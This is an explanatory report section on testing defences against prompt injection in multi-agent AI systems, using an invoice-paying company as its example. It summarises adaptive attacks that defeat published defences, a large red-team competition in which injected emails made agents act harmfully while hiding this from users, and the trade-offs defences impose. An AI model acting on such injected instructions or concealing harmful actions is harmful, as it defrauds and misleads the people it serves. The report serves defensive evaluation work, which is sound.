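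CAISI also found that the average attack success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so a single average would hide differences in both difficulty and severity.

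In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The original evaluations reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% among fixed attacks and 41.8% among adaptive ones. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Their own defence, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on two small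 models.

All of this evidence concerns single agents. Few multi-agent defences have been tested against adaptive attacks. The multi-CaMeL attacks did not adapt, and ACIARena tests its defences on a fixed set of cases. SecMAS and SafeFlow did face adaptive attacks, but the developers of each defence carried them out. The invoice company should therefore treat a low published attack success rate for a multi-agent defence as a best case.

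The warning applies most strongly to defences that depend on a model's judgement. An adaptive attacker faced with a software control, such as the register's approval rule, would look for another route, so a fair test has to include the rest of the system.

Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because the company can easily rerun them after every change of model or instructions to check whether any old attack works again.

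### Red-teaming a whole system

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission. One large published red-team exercise on agents is a public competition run by the company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user.

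Attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Even the lowest rate is concerning because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who succeeds 0.5% of the time would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts.

The success rate here also depends on the denominator, because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which most criminals can't do, but they had only one turn to influence the agent.

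According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A company whose agents run on several models could therefore start by testing the least robust model with attacks that worked on the most robust one.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty with other AI companies, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. The bounty is closer to a real deployment than a test of the model alone, but it does not test several companies' agents working together.

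The invoice company could give its own red team the single goal of making the test bank pay an unverified account. The team would start with an email address and an ordinary supplier's account, and could use any route. The company should record which control stopped each attempt. If the clerk's telephone call stopped every attempt, the company would learn little about the other controls. A second round without the call would show what they contribute.

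### Exercises between organisations

An organisation testing alone will miss some failures. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works and found that none let independently managed agents join during a run. They call for tests that allow this and follow each agent from its discovery to its removal.

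*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi) simulates part of this problem. In it, personal assistants deal with outside service providers in travel, property and insurance. They face 864 attacks, 611 on private information and 253 on security. Their position is close to the orchestrator's when the supplier's agent asks it questions. However, a simulation can't show whether the real supplier could be reached by phone on a Friday evening.

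A company and its supplier could test their controls in a joint exercise. They would connect test copies of their agents, fill them with invented invoices, and agree in advance what the attackers may touch and who can stop the exercise. The supplier might then announce that a thief has copied its key. Both sides would measure how long the warning takes to arrive, how many messages the orchestrator accepts in the meantime, and whether their logs match.

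Sharing the results is risky because criminals could also use a list of successful attacks. In Gray Swan's competition, each AI company received the attacks on its own models, while the British and American government institutes received the full set. The invoice company and its supplier could similarly exchange full details of attacks that crossed between them and each keep the rest private.

### Lost work, false alarms and delay

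A control that stops attacks may still do more harm than good if it makes agents worse at working together. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites research describing this trade-off between robustness and collaboration as a "multi-agent security tax". To measure the trade-off, an experiment needs runs both with and without an attack.

A defence can reduce task performance during an attack even if it has little effect at other times. In ACIARena, AgentVerse solved about as many coding tasks with ACI-Sentinel as without it when nobody attacked (62.2% and 60.0%). During hijacking attempts, ACI-Sentinel cut the attackers' success rate from 50.3% to 11.7%, but AgentVerse also solved fewer tasks (36.7%, down from 52.8%). At the invoice company, a defence like that would stop the theft but leave more genuine invoices unpaid during the attack.

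Evaluations also need to define "completed". In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, a pair of runs counted as completed if both ended with a result that someone could assess, whether or not it was correct. With the guard, the share of completed pairs fell from about 99.8% to 95.1% on average, and to 76.7% for one kind of attack on BCS. The loss of correct work could be larger than these figures show.

*AgentDyn* (2026) focuses on usefulness, testing whether existing defences are practical in realistic tasks. The paper acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the newest models. A company might therefore find usefulness results for a defence in one benchmark and security results in another, but have no way to combine them because the benchmarks use different models and tasks.

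False alarms receive even less attention. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations leave them out, and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate actions. At a company with 300 invoices a week, the clerk would have to check 120 of them, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each.

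Delay is easier to measure, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it for their guard. If a control adds a second to most payments and three days to the few that need a telephone call, the average delay will look harmless even though some suppliers are paid late. The company should therefore report the typical delay and the longest delays separately, and count the payments the control made late.
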